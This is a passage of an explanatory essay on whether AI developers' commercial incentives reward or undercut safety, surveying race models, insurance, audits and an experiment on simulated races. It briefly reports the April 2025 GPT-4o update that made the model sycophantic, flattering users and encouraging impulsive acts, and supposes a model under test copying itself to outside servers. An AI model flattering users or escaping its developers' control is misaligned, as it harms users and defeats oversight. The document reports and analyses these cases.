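# Commercial pressure and safety in AI development: the evidence on whether responsibility pays

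## The slogan, the incentives and what it would mean for responsibility to pay

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These frontier developers compete for the same customers, and preventing harm takes time and money. Critics say they release products fast and repair the damage later, because the company keeps the earnings from speed while other people bear most of the harm. Defenders reply that safety is good business, because carelessness drives away customers and staff and leads to lost lawsuits.

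In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Mills (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars. Goldman Sachs, Mills added, expects more than $7 trillion to go into scaling AI over five years. Developers have to outpace rivals to earn that money back. Mills also reported the opposite view, held by President Trump among others, that the threat of civil or criminal liability already gives companies a reason to make their products safe.

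People on both sides tend to argue about three questions at once, although a yes to one doesn't settle the other two. The first is whether commercial pressure leads developers to spend too little on safety. The second is whether visible responsibility, meaning safety or ethics conduct that outsiders can observe, brings a company business. The third is whether ethics boards and outside audits change what companies do.

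### From Facebook's motto to AI releases

"Move fast and break things" began as an instruction to programmers at Facebook, now Meta. *Move fast and break things*, Popik's collection of dated quotations, includes a June 2009 tweet that already put the motto in the past tense. That October, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, told an interviewer that developers who break nothing are not moving fast enough.

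The fullest statement came in February 2012, when Facebook filed to sell shares. Its *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012) included a letter from Zuckerberg to investors, whose reasoning was mostly about learning. Zuckerberg wrote that growing companies slow down because they fear mistakes more than missed opportunities, and that a programmer learns more by releasing a small version and watching what happens than by debating for days. Facebook's testing system could test thousands of versions of the site at once, and the words "Done is better than perfect" were on its walls.

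On 30 April 2014 Zuckerberg replaced the motto with "Move fast with stable infra", short for infrastructure. The aim was still speed, because fixing bugs was using up the time engineers had gained. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg Explains Why Facebook Doesn't 'Move Fast And Break Things' Anymore* quoted him on the advantage of building something "that you don't have to fix 10 times". Outside programmers also needed a stable platform for their apps. *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things* (Hoffmann, 2014) pointed out that the new motto did not address the repeated changes to features and privacy controls that had upset users' expectations. Facebook had much less reason to worry about users' lost privacy than about bugs, which slowed it down. According to *Big Tech goes back to moving fast and breaking things* (Meyer, 2023), the first half of the motto returned around 2022, when Meta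 was under financial strain.

In AI the phrase means releasing a product early, letting the public find its faults and repairing them afterwards. Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, told colleagues in an email in early 2023 that it was a fatal error to worry about "things that can be fixed later", because the first company to introduce a product would win in the long run. The New York Times saw the email, and *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!* reprints the newspaper's account.

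On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. But no test before release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. By Sunday the problem was plain, and on Monday the company began a rollback that took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI was misled by customer approval, which a company also needs in order to sell.

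### The case for speed

The same episode is also the best argument for early release. OpenAI's tests had missed the fault, and ordinary use exposed it within two days. OpenAI concluded that its tests will never catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot the rest. Meyer, who is critical of the slogan, conceded that AI systems need contact with real people to improve.

Delay also hurts the people who would have used the product. *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*, a Facebook insider's defence of the motto, argues that every second of delay robs customers of something better. The argument carries more weight for a model that doctors or scientists could be using than for a social network, where it may sound exaggerated.

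A careful company that falls behind may also end up with no say in how the technology develops. Google did much of the early work behind modern chatbots but held back from releasing one, and in early 2023 it was trying to catch up with Microsoft and OpenAI. *Google's Cautious Approach to Artificial Intelligence* quotes Wall Street Journal reporters who told that story but added that Google's caution might yet prove prudent, as Microsoft had already had to put new limits on its chatbot.

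Fixing a fault after release works if the fault appears quickly and withdrawing the product ends the harm. Flattery from a chatbot roughly meets both conditions, except for users who acted on its advice before it was withdrawn. A model that helps someone build a weapon meets neither. The argument from influence has a different weakness, because every developer can use it at the same time to justify hurrying. Formal models of AI races start from that problem.

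### Private and social return

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. If a developer's model makes fraud easier, the victims bear a cost that never appears in the developer's accounts. Externalities can also be good. When a developer publishes a safety technique, its rivals can use it for free.

Because of externalities, a safety measure's private return, which is what the company gains, differs from its social return, which is what everyone gains, including the company. Suppose a developer can choose among three measures that cost $10 million each. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

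| Measure | Gain to the developer | Gain to everyone else | Does it pay the developer? | Is it worth the cost to society? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for bad advice to customers | 15 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Blocking fraud against strangers | 4 | 20 | No | Yes |
| A safety badge that draws customers from a rival and prevents no harm | 15 | −15 | Yes | No |

A developer that buys the tests but skips the fraud protection can truthfully say that safety pays, but it still spends too little on safety. Let b(s) be what the company gains from one more dollar of safety spending when it already spends s, and let e(s) be what everyone else gains. The company stops spending where b(s) = 1, but the best level for society is where b(s) + e(s) = 1. As long as others still gain something and each extra dollar achieves less than the last, society's best level is higher, and the difference is underinvestment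 in safety. A company can also profit from "responsibility" that does nobody else any good, as with the badge in the last row.

In practice, the size of the gap depends a lot on who gets hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that harm customers from accidents that harm third parties. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so has a professional interest in insurance.) A customer who gets bad advice from a model can complain, leave or warn others. If a model under test copies itself to outside servers and commits crimes there, the strangers it harms have no such hold over the company. Market pressure therefore gives customers some protection and strangers far less. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about harms that are spread thin, arrive late or are hard to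 trace, such as sexual imagery that people make with AI without the victim's consent.

This does not mean that competition always lowers safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that companies that build products on a model may spend more on its safety than would maximise their industry's profit, while the model's developer may spend too little.

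The same caution applies to boards and audits. An audit could prevent harm without earning the company anything, or win contracts without changing the product, so higher sales at audited companies are weak evidence that audits prevent harm.

### How responsibility could pay

Customers are the most obvious source of reward. A bank might pay extra for a model that is less likely to leak its data. Zuckerberg made the general argument in his 2012 letter, writing that more and more people want services from companies that believe in something beyond profit. Actual purchases would be good evidence, such as buyers choosing the safer of two similar models at a higher price, or switching after a company misbehaves. Survey answers are weaker evidence because respondents don't have to spend any money. Trout reviews two cautions from economic theory. First, the less customers can see of a product's safety,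 the further a company's care tends to fall below the best level. A firm's reputation can partly offset this, but less so as competition increases. Second, customers pay mainly to protect themselves, so their spending may make products more reliable for them without reducing the risk to strangers.

Few people can train a frontier model, which gives those who can unusual power over their employers. If researchers prefer a responsible employer, that company can hire better people or pay them less. Evidence of this would be researchers turning down more money elsewhere, or resignations rising more at a company that breaks a safety promise than at its rivals in the same months. Recruits' statements about the mission are weaker evidence, because the company's shares may also attract them.

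An investor might accept a lower return from a responsible company, or simply think it less likely to collapse in scandal. If a company announces a safety measure and its shares rise by more than the market does that day, investors probably expect the company to gain from it. For companies without publicly traded shares, the evidence has to come from the terms on which they raise money. A more direct test is whether insurers lower a developer's premium when it adopts a safety measure. But Trout notes that a company cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to insure against a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over, or to spend money on preventing the part of the damage it could never pay for.

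Lawsuits that a precaution prevents are hard to count because they are never filed. To estimate their effect, a researcher would have to compare settlements and legal costs at companies that took the precaution with those at similar companies that did not. Courts may also struggle to assign blame. As Bengio and colleagues explain, responsibility for an AI harm can be spread across the model's developer, the company that built an application on the model, the business that deployed the application and the user.

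The last channel is regulation. A trusted company may persuade lawmakers to leave the industry alone, or help write rules that it already meets and that its rivals must spend money to satisfy. Showing this would require a law that changed because of a company's conduct and an estimate of what the original version would have cost. Even a clear result would need careful interpretation, because a company can profit from escaping a rule that the public needed. A company's reputation also depends on how other companies behave. Trout makes the comparison with an "AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant. One developer's disaster could damage the standing of all of them, so each would benefit from the others' caution and has a reason to let them pay for it.

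### Promises, signals and company form

Customers, staff, investors and insurers can reward only what they can see, and much of what they see consists of promises. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces. The most developed kind is the safety framework, a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of these efforts were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to make parts of them law.

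A company can publish a promise it has no plan to keep. A costly signal is harder to fake because it is an act that a company without the same intent would find too expensive to copy. Turning down a large contract may qualify, which is one reason Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon drew so much attention. But expense alone proves little. A company may delay a model for safety or because the model does not work yet, and outsiders cannot tell which. And once a responsible act reliably earns back its cost, indifferent companies will copy it, so outsiders can no longer use it to tell which companies are sincere.

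Some companies try to build the intent to act responsibly into their legal form by becoming public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose charters oblige directors to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. In *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens*, Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor ask whether firms may give up profit for the public good under their duties to shareholders, and whether they can keep doing so against competitors. A public benefit charter helps with the first question, but it doesn't protect a company from a rival that releases its product sooner.

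### Why a correlation is not enough

If the AI companies with the best safety records also earned the most, that would not by itself show that safety pays. The cause could just as well run the other way, which economists call reverse causation, since a rich company can afford a large safety team and can survive a delayed release. A third factor may also produce both. Talented engineers build models that sell well and behave well, and good managers tend to avoid both losses and scandals.

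Adjusting for company size or past profit helps a little, but less in AI than in most industries, because there are few frontier developers and they differ in many ways. Timing can also help if a company's conduct changed before its sales did, although a company that expects a good year may start spending on safety before the money arrives.

*The Economics of Corporate Social Responsibility*, a survey of older research on firms' voluntary attention to social and environmental matters, covers the effects on firms' performance and on society, but also reports a lack of knowledge about the latter. Even a sound finding that responsible companies earn more would therefore leave open whether anyone outside them was safer. The most useful evidence on whether responsibility raises earnings comes from cases where profit had no part in deciding which company looked responsible. For example, an experimenter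 can put safety labels on products at random, and occasionally a sudden event affects one company but not its closest rival.

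## Economic models of safety spending under competition

Economists who study AI races reduce the industry to a few companies, a prize and a danger, then work out what each company would do if it cared only about its own payoff. Because modellers have to write down their assumptions, readers can see which assumptions produce the result and ask whether those assumptions are true. The models don't predict what OpenAI or Google will do next month.

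### Two labs and a prize of 100

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two labs compete for a market worth 100. Each can be careful or fast. Labs with the same strategy split the market evenly, but if one is fast and the other careful, the fast lab gets 80 and the careful lab gets 20. Each fast lab also adds a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each lab 60 and outsiders 1,000.

If both labs are careful, each gets 50. If only one goes fast, there is a 10% chance of a disaster in which each lab loses 60, so each has an expected loss of 6. The fast lab then gets 80 minus 6, which is 74, and the careful lab gets 20 minus 6, which is 14. If both go fast, the chance of disaster is 20%, so each gets 50 minus 12, which is 38.

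| Payoff to a lab that is | if its rival is careful | if its rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 14 |
| Fast | 74 | 38 |

A lab gets 74 instead of 50 by going fast if its rival is careful, and 38 instead of 14 if its rival also goes fast. Going fast gains it 24 either way, so both labs do it, and each ends up 12 worse off than if both had been careful. Outsiders lose much more, as their expected loss rises from zero to 200.

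The gain of 24 is the 30 that a fast lab takes from its rival, minus the 6 it expects to lose in a disaster it causes. The rival's speed also exposes the lab to an expected loss of 6, but the lab can't avoid that loss by being careful, so it doesn't affect the lab's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In that race, the whole shared loss from a catastrophe cancels out in this way. The labs don't count the loss to outsiders.

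A lab does better by being careful if caution earns it a premium above 24, perhaps because customers pay a careful lab more or because better engineers join it. With a premium of 25, a careful lab gets 75 against a careful rival and 39 against a fast one, in each case more than it would get by going fast. Being careful is also the better choice if a fast lab expects to pay more than 240 for a disaster it causes, since 10% of 240 is 24. That is less than a quarter of the harm to outsiders, so a court would not have to make the lab pay for all of the harm.

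In practice, an award of 240 may still be impossible to collect, because it is more than the entire market is worth. If a lab could pay at most 100 before going bankrupt, the value of speed to that lab would fall by only 10, from 24 to 14. If victims can prove who was responsible only half the time, the award has to be even larger, exceeding 480.

Trout proposes to get around this limit by requiring frontier developers to insure against catastrophe. An insurer would charge for the risk in advance and require minimum safety measures, and it would not have to choose between spending on safety and spending on a better product. In the example, a policy covering 240 of damage would cost a fast lab about 24. The scheme needs an insurer that could pay such a claim, but Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, warned in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that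 some AI harms may be too large for insurers as well.

Bengio and colleagues make the same market-failure argument in general terms in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and add that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Governments face a similar choice if they think other countries won't adopt comparable safety measures. Developers also keep much of what they learn from their own tests private, which must make it harder for careful companies to earn a premium. The argument explains why companies might spend too little on safety, but not how large the shortfall is.

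### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report published as a journal article in 2016. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

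A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the difference between the team's own success and a rival's is e. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε, but this matters only in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

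s = μ / (en),

or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. The teams are then at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by departing alone.

When μ (how much teams can differ in capability) and e (the enmity between them) both equal 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, giving a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%. If enmity falls to one half, two teams take every precaution, but five teams still face a 60% chance of disaster. A higher μ always makes the race safer, because reducing safety rarely changes who wins when capabilities differ widely.

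Information about capabilities makes disaster more likely. With two teams, and μ and e both at 1, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, whether each team learns only its own capability or everyone's capability is public. A team has reason to take more risk if it knows it is weak, or if it is leading and can see a rival close behind.

These results depend on a race that happens once and has a single winner. In the model, competitors have no customers who might care about safety, and they can't see a rival slow down and respond. The formula is useful for identifying what raises or lowers the danger, but its percentages can't be applied to real companies because nobody has measured μ or e.

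### More competitors, and races that nobody wants

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of doom but delays AGI's arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, more of those resources go to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. This matches most of Armstrong and colleagues' results, although in their model extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot.

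There is also a critical number of firms above which they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The two-lab example can produce something similar if the disaster's cost to each lab rises from 60 to 280. Two fast labs then get 50 minus 56, or −6 each, so both would be better off if the technology did not exist. Each still races, because a lab that turns careful while its rival stays fast gets 20 minus 28, or −8, and one that leaves the market gets −28, since the rival's disaster would still hit it. Dziuda gives the same reason in an account of the research by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three authors work: a catastrophe affects firms whether or not they take part, so they may as well try to win.

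This may explain why some executives warn about AI, ask for regulation and keep building it. In the original example, both labs would vote for a law that forced them to be careful, since each would get 50 instead of 38. A call for regulation could therefore be both sincere and self-interested. It could also be an attempt to burden rivals, and the model does not distinguish between these motives.

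Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the danger depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. With few firms, according to the Harris School, extra resources may make development safer because each firm can do both kinds of work. A cap on computing power could then increase the danger. Mergers could help in some cases, but they would reduce the benefits that competition usually brings to customers.

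These results depend on the assumptions that being first is extremely valuable and that each dollar spent on safety leaves one less for speeding up development. But some safety work also makes AI models more useful, for instance by making them follow instructions more reliably, which weakens the trade-off.

### When fear of disaster slows the race

If a disaster would hurt the labs badly enough, they should want to avoid it for selfish reasons. In the two-lab example, this happens when each lab would lose more than 300, because 10% of that loss exceeds the 30 a lab takes from its rival by moving fast. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race without a fixed end and examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government telling them to.

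At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety, which includes alignment research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level of safety. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's progress.

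The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as bad as it is in the model:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the kind that Fudenberg and Koh mainly study has them pacing side by side with safety forever.
- Above (1 − g)α, all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium, but keeping pace with safety is.
- Between the two limits, both are equilibria.

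The term 1 − g is how much faster firms progress when they race than when they keep pace with safety. When both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is lower than that, both are better off racing. The upper limit applies to a firm whose rival will race regardless. By slowing down, that firm gives up growth of (1 − g)α from its own progress, and its rival's progress hurts it either way. It therefore takes a higher hazard to make the firm slow down alone.

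In the middle range, the firms can get stuck racing. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a hazard of 0.9 and with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which put the limits of the range at 0.5 and 1. Both firms would do better by pacing together, but a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start.

Faster safety research and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain. But if capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader keeps racing even when pacing is an equilibrium, because safety would take too long to catch up.

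The result depends on the disaster wiping out all the firms' future earnings. The model doesn't include harm to outsiders, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would slow down more readily if they took it into account. A developer that stays in business after its AI model helps thousands of fraudsters doesn't face a total loss of earnings, so it lacks this reason for restraint.

Restraint is also harder if companies can hide their progress, and developers use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where rivals see a new model only after a delay. As long as the hazard never rises above the upper limit, pacing in the middle range then survives only if the delay is short enough. Suppose the two labs in the earlier example compete for a new prize of 100 every year, and each values next year's money at 90% of this year's. Each stays careful until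 it finds out that the other has gone fast, and then goes fast for good. A lab that cheats gets 74 a year instead of 50 until its rival finds out, and 38 a year afterwards. Cheating is profitable if the rival takes four years to find out, but not if it takes three or fewer. If the labs value next year's money at only 60% of this year's, cheating is profitable even if the rival finds out after one year.

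This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information made the race more dangerous. But in their model, each team chooses once and can't react to the others. In a longer race, seeing what a rival does lets a firm reward restraint and punish speed.

### Gan's 18 and 69 months

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a numerical model of a race between three labs. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to making its AI models more capable, 5% to safety research, and the rest to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Without a catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's total value, and arriving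 earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it.

Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous stages. Gan asks how much danger one more month of delay must remove before a lab accepts it. For a rule that binds all three labs, the answer is 0.25% a month, which is just the cost of waiting for profits. (The unit is cumulative hazard, which is close to probability when both are small.)

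A lab that decides alone counts its own loss from a catastrophe but ignores the losses of the other two. It therefore asks for three times as much, 0.75%. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Delay also lowers the lab's odds of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. The total is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of the industry's value and κ the strength of the contest, meaning how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds. With three labs this comes to about 8.3% a month, 33 times what the common rule requires.

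| How the three labs choose their speed | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each for itself | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each for itself, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule for all, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

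The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reflect its judgment. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets κ to produce that share. The model calculates only the slower paths.

The contest and the hazard externality both add to the risk, but whether the contest causes most of the problem depends on the order in which Gan removes them and on a guess about the chance of catastrophe. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If Gan removes the externality first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The average is 65%, but it drops to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

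The 69-month figure also depends on the odd assumption that labs' total computing power would keep doubling every six months for nearly six years, growing almost 3,000-fold, while labs used almost none of it to improve their models. Investors might well stop paying for chips if the models had nearly stopped improving. The common rule maximises the labs' joint profit. It leaves out customers' gains from better models and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so the speed it sets may not be the best for society.

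In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from getting ahead. In the model, if audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of computing power, racing labs would put all of the remaining 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With a common rule on speed, the same safety effort would reduce it to about 4%.

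A drop of 21 points would be a large benefit, so this result is not an argument against audits. It shows that labs may offset part of a safety improvement by going faster, as a driver with better brakes might. Gan represents audits only as extra or more productive safety research and does not model how well auditors work. Giving auditors the power to hold back a release would be a different policy, because it would also limit speed.

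Complete openness would also slow the race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan admits that real releases fall well short of this. They come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what the labs publish.

### Does one lab's restraint slow the others?

The models differ on how rivals react when one developer slows down. In the two-lab example, the rival doesn't react, because it gains 24 by going fast whether or not the other lab slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find, according to the Harris School, that if one company convincingly commits to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off.

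In Gan's model, how rivals react when one lab slows down depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. The rivals become more likely to win, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down too. But their odds of winning may also move closer to even, where a head start makes the most difference, which is a reason to speed up. They slow down if the prize, divided by what each surviving lab is worth without it, is larger than N(N − 2), where N is the number of labs. This threshold is 0 for two labs, so the rival always slows down. It is 3 for three labs, 8 for four and 15 for five. In a crowded market, a careful company could therefore make its rivals speed up.

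Gan's main case is exactly at the threshold, so a small act of restraint by one lab does not change what the other two do. But if one lab drastically cuts its research share, to 0.06%, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction in risk is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

These thresholds assume that rivals can see and believe the restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which predates the same authors' model of pacing, drops that assumption. Two firms advance until they stop, and stopping is final. While both are active, each has an extra reason to continue because it wants to keep up with the other. Once one stops, the other continues only while the extra profit from pulling ahead outweighs the added risk. So once the firms reach a certain point, if one stops, the other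 will too. Because both know this, neither goes past that point.

That works if each firm sees immediately what the other does and trusts it to act rationally. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster is certain, since neither expects the other to respond in time. If each strongly suspects that the other will never stop, both always race until disaster is certain. Better monitoring can even hurt at first. When trust is moderate, learning sooner tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first, so an early stop that both would have made may no longer happen.

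The disagreement is partly about what restraint means. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume a commitment that rivals believe, and in *Racing to Ruin* a stop is permanent. A real company that delays an AI system can resume work the following month. A pledge it can quietly drop gives a rival much less reason to slow down than these two economic models suggest.

### Where competition rewards safety

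In the race models, safety does not attract customers. Askell and colleagues start from other industries, where safety often does attract customers if they can tell how safe a product is. Courts and regulators add to the pressure to make products safe. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and the market already make these companies bear more of the cost of their failures.

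They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Buyers can't inspect a neural network, and developers themselves may misjudge how dangerous a model is. AI was also subject to little targeted regulation in 2019. Several jurisdictions have since introduced rules on transparency and incident reporting, but Bengio and colleagues consider them too recent to judge.

Askell and colleagues also questioned whether being first is worth so much. A later entrant can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer rules, and some studies of other industries find that these benefits often outweigh the advantages of being first. The result of the two-lab example depends heavily on the size of the first mover's advantage. If a fast lab beats a careful one only 55 to 45, speed brings in 5 at an expected cost of 6, so both labs choose to be careful even without a premium or lawsuit.

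Where companies do profit from being first, they need a way to cooperate. Askell and colleagues say this is easier if the companies trust each other, if they gain a lot from joint restraint and lose a lot without it, and if a company loses little by being the only careful one and gains little by cheating. In the two-lab example, a lab loses a lot by being the only careful one and gains a lot by cheating. Trust alone wouldn't help there, since a lab that is certain its rival will be careful still gains 24 by going fast.

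Tsoy has the strongest result in favour of competition. In Tsoy's economic model, a provider sells access to a language model to several firms that compete for the same customers, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency bears the fines or the damage to its reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training.

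In Tsoy's model, an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. With five agencies whose services are fairly similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency gains about 2.3 times as much from cutting its costs alone as from all five cutting theirs together. The extra gain comes from business it takes from rivals, so agencies spend more on safety than would be best for their joint profit. Competition encourages safety in this model because safety wins customers, whereas it encourages speed in Gan's model, where customers go to the faster company.

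This offers little reassurance about frontier developers, because they are in the provider's position. A safer model benefits every agency, but the provider gets only part of that value back through its fees, so it may spend too little on safety. The agencies would be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but they don't because each negotiates separately. The provider spends more when it has more customers, because one round of safety training serves them all, and it may spend more if it charges a subscription instead of a fee for each use. Fiercer competition between agencies can lower total safety spending, because it leaves them with less profit to protect.

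In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard for the provider also works better than audits do in Gan's. It never lowers total investment in safety, although a very strict standard could drive the provider out of the market. But the companies in Tsoy's model can't respond by speeding up, because they aren't in a race. The model also leaves out catastrophic risk and covers only lesser faults that more training data can reduce. The industry's joint profit excludes most harm to other people, so spending more on safety than would maximise that profit may still be too little.

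The two kinds of model can therefore both be right about the same company, since they deal with different harms.

### What anyone has measured

Very few of the numbers in these models come from data. The best-supported assumption is probably Tsoy's, that accidents become rarer along a regular curve as safety training increases. Researchers have measured such curves for the general performance of language models, but Tsoy does not test whether costly accidents follow them.

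The value of a head start matters more for the race models, and nobody in this work has measured it for frontier AI. Gan infers from an assumed speed that a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. If a lead counted for half as much, the chance of catastrophe in a race would be 49% instead of 75%. Data on how quickly customers move to a better AI model could narrow the estimate. If they switch within weeks, being first is worth less than the race models assume.

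The chance of catastrophe is even harder to estimate, because there is no record of past cases. Gan takes 25% as a lower figure from forecasters asked about an AI takeover by 2100, and also cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. These are opinions, and they aren't quite estimates of what the model needs, which is the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race. Gan's calculation also fails if that chance is below about 12%, because labs would then have so little to fear that they would race harder than Gan assumes, even if speed didn't improve their odds of winning.

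Askell and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that companies want only profit. They don't find this plausible, and they warn that treating companies this way could help make it true. Staff and founders may accept lower profits for the sake of safety, which would have the same effect as part of the missing premium of 24. Researchers can run experiments with volunteers to test whether customers would supply the rest and whether people speed up when a rival does.

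## Experiments with simulated races, product labels and job offers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave when a rival takes risks. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and paired them to run imaginary companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which advanced their company one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced it one and a half steps.

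### A race for a £2 prize

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest when the race ended won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. In every round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose the safe move and 2 each if both chose the unsafe one. If their moves differed, the unsafe player got 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6.

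At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had made unsafe moves half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers did not face this risk, but they had only their small earnings from each round.

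Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their predictions and planned tests, putting them on record before collecting any data. They expected players to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk to predict unsafe moves, and measured this attitude by asking each player to choose one of six coin-flip gambles.

Neither prediction came true. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round on. Players chose the unsafe move about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict what they did in the race.

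The rules may explain why the higher risk made no difference. The table shows a player's expected points in a nine-round race (the average length under the rules) against a rival who always plays safe.

| Player's moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One unsafe, eight safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| All unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

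A lead of half a step is enough to win, so a single unsafe move adds at least 40 points whatever the maximum risk. Raising the maximum greatly hurts players who are always unsafe, but it hardly affects those who make one unsafe move. The rival can then make an unsafe move too, which cancels the advantage and tempts the first player to make another.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% level only after seeing that players weren't behaving as their model predicted. At that level players made unsafe moves 64% of the time, significantly more than at the other two levels. But this group played later, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a 60% maximum. In a regression that controls for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference is no longer statistically significant.

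### Copying a rival and falling behind

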